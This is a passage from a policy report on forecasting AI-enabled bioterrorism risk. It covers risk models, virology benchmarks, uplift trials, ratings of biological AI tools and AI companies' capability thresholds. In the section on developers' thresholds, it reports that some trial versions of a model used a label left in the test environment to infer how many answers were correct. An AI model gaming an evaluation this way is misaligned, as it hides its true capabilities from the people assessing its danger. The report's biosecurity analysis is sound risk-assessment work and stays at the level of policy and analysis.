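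The first of these two surveys also casts some doubt on the earlier conditional forecasts. It took place after AI had reached the virologists' score, so the 2025 study implied a median near 1.5%, but the actual median was 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys had different participants and defined the event slightly differently. Even so, people may be less alarmed by a development once it arrives than they said they would be, perhaps because they can then examine the test and see its limits.

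### Building the risk from steps

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, uses the step-by-step approach. Its model covers attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. It estimates the probability of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a lower threshold than the 100,000 deaths used in the forecasting surveys.

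The model multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the education and money to make an attempt;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles and avoid the police;
- the share who would want to do it in a given year;
- the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it did.

Righetti estimated the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. By the published figures, about 150,000 people in the first group have enough money. If 20% of them could make a virus, that leaves 30,000, and if 67% of those could also get past the other obstacles, about 20,000 remain. Righetti assumes that 0.3 in every million would try in a given year, which gives 0.006 attacks a year, or about one every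 170 years. A 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic brings the annual risk to 0.12%. The same steps for the other two groups add about 0.04 percentage points. The total of 0.16% is close to Righetti's published 0.15%, which comes from running the model 100,000 times with each number drawn at random from a range.

Righetti then supposed that AI had passed two thresholds: a controlled trial had shown that it enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of security experts had rated the attack plans it helped to write as satisfactory. If nobody added safeguards, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These death tolls are averages over all possible outcomes. Almost every year would have no deaths from such an attack, but a very rare year could have millions.

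Multiplying the same parameters together attributes about three-quarters of the baseline risk to the biologists with doctorates, although they are a small minority of the people who might succeed. In the AI scenario, about 60% of the risk comes from the science graduates, because there are so many of them. Safeguards that focus on a small professional community would therefore cover most of the baseline risk but much less of the risk in the AI scenario.

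Part of the increase comes from more people attempting an attack, rather than from greater skill. Righetti assumed that more people would be tempted to try if AI made success more likely, and so doubled the willingness of both the science graduates and the general public. Without this assumption, the calculated risk is about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Tests of AI systems cannot measure this effect because it depends on how potential attackers would react.

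The model is more useful for showing how obstacles interact than for its headline figure. When Righetti raised only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000. Each obstacle limits the damage from losing another, so assessing them one at a time can badly underestimate the risk of losing several at once.

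Probability alone can understate how much a threat has grown. In a further scenario, AI would also help to find new viruses with epidemic potential. The annual risk would rise only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000, because Righetti assumed that the resulting epidemics would be much deadlier.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Righetti's 90% range for the baseline risk is 0.02% to 1.4% a year, and the range for the first AI scenario is 0.15% to 13%. These ranges are wide and overlap, so a high estimate of the risk without the new AI abilities can exceed a low estimate of the risk with them.

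Multiplying the estimates for each step in the chain also combines their errors. Suppose each of four estimates could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the product will typically be within a factor of about nine of the true value. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81. Related errors are quite plausible here, since someone who overestimates terrorists' laboratory skills may also overestimate their other skills.

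The evidence is also much better for some steps than for others. Education statistics give a reasonable count of people with the right degrees, and records of past epidemics show how deadly they can be. Public evidence on how many people want to cause an epidemic is poor, though intelligence agencies may know more. The experts and superforecasters in the 2025 survey split into two camps on whether any known virus could start an epidemic if released, and Righetti gave their answers little weight. The published analysis also leaves out some of the reasoning on this step because it is sensitive. That caution is sensible, but a treaty body with no access to the private material would have to take one of the most disputed numbers on trust.

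When direct evidence is lacking, Righetti looks for comparable cases. To estimate how long a would-be attacker would keep trying, Righetti uses past terrorist plots, then checks the result against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. The estimate is that only about a third of those who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and about 8% for a year. If that is right, an AI system would have to speed up the work a great deal to help most novices, because they would give up before a modest improvement made any difference. The studies of dieters and gym members may not generalise to terrorists, and Righetti uses them only as a rough check.

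Long chains can also bias the answer downwards, which is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Six steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of 1.6%. But people who get through the first step may be unusually able and determined, and so more likely to get through the second. If the true chance at each step is 70%, the overall chance is nearly 12%. Righetti warned reviewers about this and asked them for an overall estimate as well as one for each step, so they could depart from the model if its answer looked wrong.

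Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work in spring 2025, each advised to spend about five hours on it. Across all eleven, the median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year without the AI abilities and 0.6% with them, slightly below Righetti's own figures. The specialists' medians alone were 0.2% and 0.6%. For some steps, individual reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The typical reviewer's range also widened at later steps, from a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

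The reviewers' medians are similar to Righetti's, but this supports the model only modestly because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates. The model and the 2025 survey are also not independent. Righetti worked on both and used survey answers to set some of the model's values, and the five superforecasters had taken part in the survey. The two baselines, 0.15% and 0.3%, are therefore weaker evidence that the risk is a few tenths of a per cent than two independent estimates would be.

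Righetti's baseline of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulations. Multiplying the 0.15% risk by the assumed average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year. The difference probably arises because a few enormous epidemics raise the average without moving the median. The higher figure is more relevant for a government that wants to insure against the worst cases.

### From one year to a treaty cycle

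These estimates are for a single year, while BWC members plan from one Review Conference to the next. To convert an annual risk into a risk over several years, start with the chance that nothing happens. If the annual risk is p, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is whatever is left:

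P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.3% a year, for example, the chance of five years without an event is 0.997^5, or 98.5%, so the chance of at least one event is 1.5%. The table shows the results of the formula for the estimates above.

| Estimate | One year | Three years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, median expert's baseline | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| With AI help for half of non-experts and both safeguards | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
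| With the same AI help and no safeguards | 1.25% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| With AI that matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% | 4.4% | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| Lone-attacker epidemic, Righetti's baseline | 0.15% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Lone-attacker epidemic, first AI scenario | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

A risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about one in seven over ten years. The disagreement among forecasters also becomes large over that period. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the ten-year risk is 0.05% at the lower quartile and 9.6% at the upper quartile. A longer horizon doesn't average this out, because a forecaster who has the annual rate wrong has it wrong in every year.

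The formula assumes a constant rate, and nothing in the surveys supports that assumption. The forecasters gave a probability only for 2028. AI abilities, safeguards and attackers' intentions could change within five years, and one large attack would change the odds of another by prompting new controls or imitators.

If the annual risk changes, the calculation uses each year's own figure. For example, if the risk is 0.3% a year for two years and AI then raises it to 1.5% a year for three, the chance of no event is 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.985 × 0.985 × 0.985, or about 95%, so the five-year risk is 5.0%. That is more than three times the result for a steady 0.3%, and well below the 7.3% for a steady 1.5%. When a capability arrives can therefore matter as much as how much it raises the risk.

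More recent forecasts also suggest that the rate will depend heavily on how AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Counting from mid-2026 to the end of each of those years, the slow scenario implies an annual risk of about 0.02% until 2030 and nearly 0.05% afterwards, while the rapid one implies about 0.2% throughout. A constant rate therefore fits the rapid scenario fairly well but not the slow one.

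These newer figures cover every way in which AI might cause a catastrophe, so they are not estimates of biological risk. In the same survey, forecasters also considered much smaller events, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often expected these to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often mentioned deliberate weaponisation by people. A delegate who used the survey as evidence about biological weapons would be claiming more than it supports.

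### Can such small probabilities mean anything?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt these numbers, because there are almost no past cases to base them on. Nobody has ever deliberately started an epidemic of the kind Righetti models. A review that Righetti cites counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. Even the number of past cases is disputed if accidents are included, because some researchers suspect that the 1977 influenza outbreak began with a laboratory leak.

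Fifty years without such an epidemic would be very weak evidence about a rate this low, because that outcome is likely under any of these estimates. Its probability is 99.8% if the annual risk is 0.005%, 86% if it is 0.3%, and about 61% if it is 1%. The 2028 result will also add little if no such epidemic occurs, because forecasters who said 0.005% and those who said 1% will both have expected that.

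Severity raises a similar problem. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, points out that even the simplest calculation of losses requires the analyst to specify how large they would be if the event happened. Historical data provide a guide for natural epidemics, but a deliberate epidemic might be worse because someone chose the virus, or milder because the virus was badly made. The paper also notes that it is hard to anticipate every route to extreme harm. A chain of six steps describes one route and assigns no probability to routes the analyst did not think of.

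Defenders of conditional forecasts usually argue that the forecasts can rank measures by how much they lower the risk, even when the level of risk is uncertain. If the experts' figures were all ten times too high, the two safeguards would reduce the annual risk from 0.125% to 0.04% instead of from 1.25% to 0.4%, which is still a cut of about two-thirds. A measure that cut the risk by half as much would still rank second. The ranking holds as long as every figure is wrong by the same factor.

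The estimates give this some support. Forecasters disagree enormously about the level of risk, but the groups' median estimates of how much AI would multiply it are much closer together.

| Forecasters | What they assumed about AI | Annual risk before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues | It matches the best team of virologists | 0.3% to 1.5% | 5 times |
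| The same experts | It enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% to 1.25% | 4 times |
| Righetti | It passes the laboratory and planning thresholds | 0.15% to 1.0% | 7 times |
| Righetti's six specialist reviewers | The same | 0.2% to 0.6% | 3 times |
| Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues | It makes novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks | 0.3% to 0.7% | 2 times |
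| The same forecasters | Half of novices succeed at those tasks | 0.3% to 1.3% | 4 times |

The rows describe different assumptions and events, so an exact match would be a coincidence. Medians also hide the disagreement within each group. Still, twofold to sevenfold increases are far easier to work with than individual estimates that differ by a factor of 200.

A ranking can show which of two equally expensive safeguards to choose, but a government deciding whether to pay for either needs to know the absolute risk. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure for the value of a life. A safeguard that prevented them all for $30 billion a year would be well worth the money. If the risk were ten times smaller, the benefit would be $10 billion a year, and the same safeguard would cost three times what it was worth.

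The conditional figures can also be wrong in ways that don't cancel out. For instance, experts may overrate DNA screening and underrate controls on AI models. The 0.4% figure is for the two safeguards together, so it doesn't show which contributes more. And when people imagine a world where governments have made screening compulsory, they may picture governments that are more careful in general, and credit screening with some of the benefit of that extra care.

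Comparing different threats is harder than comparing safeguards against one of them. Righetti's model leaves out states and large organisations, and the surveys combine them with lone attackers and laboratory accidents. None of these estimates covers secret state programmes separately, though they are the danger that the BWC most directly addresses. If a treaty body compared a lone-attacker figure from one study with a state-programme figure from another, it could not assume that both were wrong by the same factor. One threat might rank higher only because the forecasters who assessed it were more pessimistic.

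## How do tests show whether a forecast threat has arrived?

A conditional forecast is more useful when someone can tell whether its condition has been met. For example, once a model had matched the best team of virologists on the test in the 2025 forecasting survey, governments knew when the condition had been met and no longer had to guess the year.

Tests can show that a forecast threat has arrived only if people agree beforehand what to measure and what result will count. Each measurement covers only part of the path to an attack. A model may give expert advice that a beginner can't carry out, and a beginner who can may not want to harm anyone. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge tests for AI models, trials of how much the models help people, ratings of biological AI tools, and the danger thresholds that AI companies set for their own models.

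### Knowledge tests

The forecasters' condition referred to the Virology Capabilities Test, which the US non-profit SecureBio developed to measure how well models solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and checked the test's 322 questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AI companies report scores on the test in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

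Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. To get the mark, a test-taker must choose every true statement and no false ones. With four statements there are 16 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. With ten there are 1,024 possible answers, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

Specialists find the test hard. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). In 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.8% on it.

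That is two and a half times the experts' average, but the all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the difference. Suppose each question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one separately. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 22% of questions right, while someone who judges 91% correctly will get about 56% right. On that assumption, the model still has a large advantage, with fewer than half as many errors on individual statements as the experts.

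OpenAI uses three other tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The expert score in the table is roughly what the top fifth of experts achieved, except for the tacit knowledge test, where OpenAI used the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Format | Expert score | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose all the true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
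| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain in writing how to fix errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose one of four answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain in writing how to fix errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, which can hide what a model knows, so this column gives an upper limit. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra scores above the experts if refusals count as correct and below them otherwise. It also scores below them on ProtocolQA however OpenAI counts refusals, so a delegate who sees only the virology score will get too simple a picture.

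OpenAI is considering dropping two of the tests because it thinks they may be saturated, meaning that they can no longer distinguish between strong models. Dropping them makes sense for a company that wants to learn about its next model, but it would make it harder for a treaty body to compare results from 2027 and 2032, since that requires at least some tests to stay the same.

### Trials with people

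Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. The organisers give one group language models and internet access, give the other only internet access, and compare the results.

Zhang and colleagues ran a trial of this kind on computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The headline result, that novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer with and without a model, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

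On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with language models, which was higher than the experts' score. Only ten people took the written tests, each answering many questions, so a few unusually strong or weak participants could have changed these scores considerably. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign that the safeguards had caused them difficulty.

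The models made no clear difference on a long virology exercise, where the group with them scored 53% and the group without them 58%. The organisers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, which Zhang and colleagues think turned a search problem into a reading exercise. The organisers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result needs some caution. It still fits the definition of uplift, because how much a model adds depends on what people already have.

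Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Its null result led some forecasters to lower their estimates. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Between late June and late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

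The test had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

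Only four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the work, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.6.

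The two trials used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain why novices gained so much more on screen-based tasks than in the laboratory. The tasks and the kind of help people needed were different. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

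### What a null result can tell us

The lack of a significant difference between the groups does not rule out a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. At such a low success rate, a trial would need about 400 people in each group, roughly five times as many as this one had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

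Still, a standard calculation from the success counts suggests that the models are unlikely to have raised the trial's completion rate by more than about seven percentage points. In the risk model described earlier, Righetti assumed that AI would enable an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The trial's tasks were easier, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached Righetti's threshold for people like the participants working for eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about graduates with more training or people who keep trying for a year.

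Some of the difficulties came from the models' mistakes, and newer, more accurate models could remove them. During the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Other difficulties came from the users. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded an image for them to examine, and those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells. People may get better at using the models with practice, even if the models don't change. Poor manual technique and contaminated samples will probably take longer to overcome, unless automated equipment takes over the work.

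A treaty body should therefore cite the null result with its date. It would be a mistake to use it in 2027 as proof that current models give novices no help, or to assume that their help has grown in line with their test scores. To find out, researchers need to repeat the same tasks with newer models and more people. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Governments might still want to pay for later trials themselves.

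Developers also test how much their models help experts, usually in smaller and less controlled exercises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Teams worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model.

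Those figures suggest that the model saved a lot of time, but they are opinions, because no group worked without it for comparison. The plans were also poor, with none scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably not yet dangerous enough to cross Anthropic's higher threshold, but doubts that this kind of exercise would catch a sudden jump in advance.

### Ratings of biological AI tools

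Written exams can't test most biological AI tools, because the tools take sequences or structures as input and don't answer questions. In a January 2026 webinar, Zakaria (2026, *Global Risk Index*) described these tools as a different threat surface from language models. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created the index to grade them.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, describes the index as based on whether a tool has abilities that someone could misuse, how mature it is, and how easily people can get it. Maturity and availability matter because a capable tool that barely works outside its developer's laboratory is a different problem from one that anyone can download and run.

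For the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, RAND and its partner rated 57 of the most advanced tools. They graded 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning the tool should be assessed further case by case. The other 29, about half, were in neither group. The earlier finding that about eight of the 13 highest-rated tools were fully open source also comes from this index.

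The total of 13 is a count of tools that experts consider worrying, so it doesn't measure how likely an attack is. If the total rose to 20, the danger wouldn't necessarily have grown by half, since the new tools might duplicate what the old ones could do. A single new tool with an ability that none of the others had could matter more.

RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are "mostly static and descriptive" and is building the Risk Index Observatory to keep the ratings up to date. It plans to find new tools with automated web searches, sort them with a specialised language model, and have experts review those that seem most important. A separate calculator will let developers enter a tool's characteristics and receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards.

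Regular updates would considerably improve multi-year judgements. BWC members could see whether worrying abilities were spreading, and how long they took to move from restricted tools to open ones. However, RAND will publish only summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for "trusted government audiences". Manlangit and colleagues note that the index also omits the names of the tools it rated. This is a sensible precaution against helping attackers, but a government outside the trusted group would have to accept grades it could not check.

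Rating tools one at a time has another weakness now that AI agents can operate them. Teran found in spring 2026 that AI coding agents had matured in ways that made computational biology easier to enter. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) pays particular attention to agents' use of biological tools. An agent might combine several tools with modest ratings to do something that none could do alone. An index would have to rate combinations to detect this, and there are far more combinations than tools.

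Laboratory results can be firmer evidence of progress than a rating. The AI-designed bacteriophages described earlier confirmed the forecast that AI could write a working viral genome, at least for viruses that infect bacteria. Most of those designs failed, so a much higher success rate would be further progress, whereas another handful of similar viruses would add little.

Better AI design tools don't always make a biological threat more relevant. After researchers found that some AI-redesigned sequences could get past the checks on DNA orders, screening providers largely patched the weakness. This made the threat less relevant, even though the design tools were as capable as before.

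### Developers' own thresholds

The largest AI companies have policies that tie safeguards to a model's level of ability. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without a person. Similarly, Anthropic's CB-1 level covers giving people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers new weapons of the kind that now require extremely specialised expertise.

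Since 2025, both companies have treated several models as having reached the lower level. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help covered by an earlier version of its threshold, and released it with stronger protections, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). That summer, OpenAI classed *ChatGPT agent* as High while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices. It gave the same rating to *GPT-5* and, in 2026, to GPT-6 Astra.

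"Treated as High" is therefore a precaution, and OpenAI says that further laboratory trials could change its conclusion about Astra. Precautions of this kind still limit what users can do with a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public version with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted version that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use.

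Neither company has declared that a model has reached the higher level, but Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That kind of help may matter more for the BWC than the novice threshold, because states are the most obvious well-resourced actors. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

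The evidence for these decisions is weaker than the firm labels make it seem. OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical level measure how well a model predicts the results of biological experiments, such as how changing a protein will affect its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. But OpenAI says the thresholds for its three new tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after finding that some trial versions of the model had used a label left in the computer environment to work out how many answers were correct. Using such a clue can raise a model's score even if the model knows no more biology.

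Anthropic's testing relies heavily on a small number of people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the company's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but notes that some of the key exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The review also estimates that human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the resources allowed to the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings.

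The companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. "Not met" may therefore mean different things in different years, though it may be reasonable to update a definition as understanding improves. A treaty body would need to keep the wording of each threshold along with the result.

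Better reporting would make test results easier to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three developers' spring 2025 reports against STREAM, a checklist of the information outsiders need to judge a test. A scientific body could ask companies to complete such a checklist before it relies on their results.

Even a perfectly reported threshold covers only the models of the company that set it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average, but people who download such a model can remove its safeguards. These companies' policies also don't cover specialised biological tools or any private models that governments may have.

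Companies can see what some of their users attempt, which tests can't show. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't rule out legitimate research, and a blocked account doesn't show how far its user would have got. Still, the case is some evidence about whether people with scientific training might seek this kind of help, and the likelihood of that is among the least certain numbers in the risk models. Outsiders learn of such cases only when a company notices them and chooses to publish them.

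## How far ahead can the judgements be trusted?

The clearest miss so far is the 2025 survey's median forecast that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The forecast was too late by at least five years, about the interval between two Review Conferences. Most experts expected the other abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but AI has probably already reached one of them, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

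The model reached the virologists' score within months of the survey, so the experts' error was mostly about how good models already were. Organisers can easily reduce that kind of error by showing participants the latest test scores before asking for forecasts, but a mistaken view of how fast AI is improving is harder to correct.

### The record on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later came about.

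| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four errors were related, because anyone who underrated language models in general would have made all of them. But they were all in the same direction.

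The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000.

Forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory. Before the trial's results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of participants would complete the three central tasks. The median forecasts were 27% for those with language models and 12% for those with only the internet, well above the actual 5.2% and 6.6%. The forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for beginners and overestimated how much AI would help. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest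 off, with a median of 40% for the group with language models, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

In these cases, people underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how quickly machines or beginners would succeed at physical tasks. There are too few cases to make this a rule. Still, if a panel responded to the wrong virology date by moving all its forecast dates earlier, it might correct its forecasts of test scores but make its forecasts of laboratory work worse.

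In the tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. A panel could start from the trend and ask members to justify any departure from it.

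The scored questions covered only about three years, so they don't show how much accuracy declines over longer periods. The next large group of answers is due in 2030, when the institute hopes to learn how accuracy over five to eight years relates to short-run accuracy. Those results will come too late for the Tenth Review Conference but in time for the Eleventh.

### How quickly a judgement ages

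METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times skilled people on each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's score is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. METR calls this score a "time horizon", but it measures the difficulty of tasks and is unrelated to the period that a judgement covers.

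The best public models scored a task length of about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that task length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 17 times in five years. METR had earlier estimated a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. The table shows how much task length would grow at the new rate and at one doubling every seven months.

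| Period | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 times | 3 times |
| Three years | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| Five years | 100,000 times | 380 times |

The choice of growth rate makes a difference of more than 250-fold after five years. Extrapolating the older trend, METR projected that models would reach tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) in 2030. If task length instead doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would reach that level in about September 2027. Anyone who used the earlier estimate in a five-year plan in 2025 would already have to bring it forward by two or three years.

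The figure of 100,000 illustrates ageing but would make a poor forecast. Multiplied by 27 hours, it gives a task that would take one person more than 1,000 years of full-time work, far longer than any task METR has. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) called speculation about months-long or years-long tasks "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length need collaboration.

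The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the scores for individual models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to over 20. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a consistent error in the human times could more than double the scores or cut them by more than half. The rate could still change, as the gap between METR's two estimates of it suggests.

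A bigger problem for biology is that METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled similarly fast, every two to six months, on science questions and mathematics contests. Progress on science questions may carry over to biological advice, but it is much weaker evidence about laboratory work. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software on tasks that required a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about two minutes.

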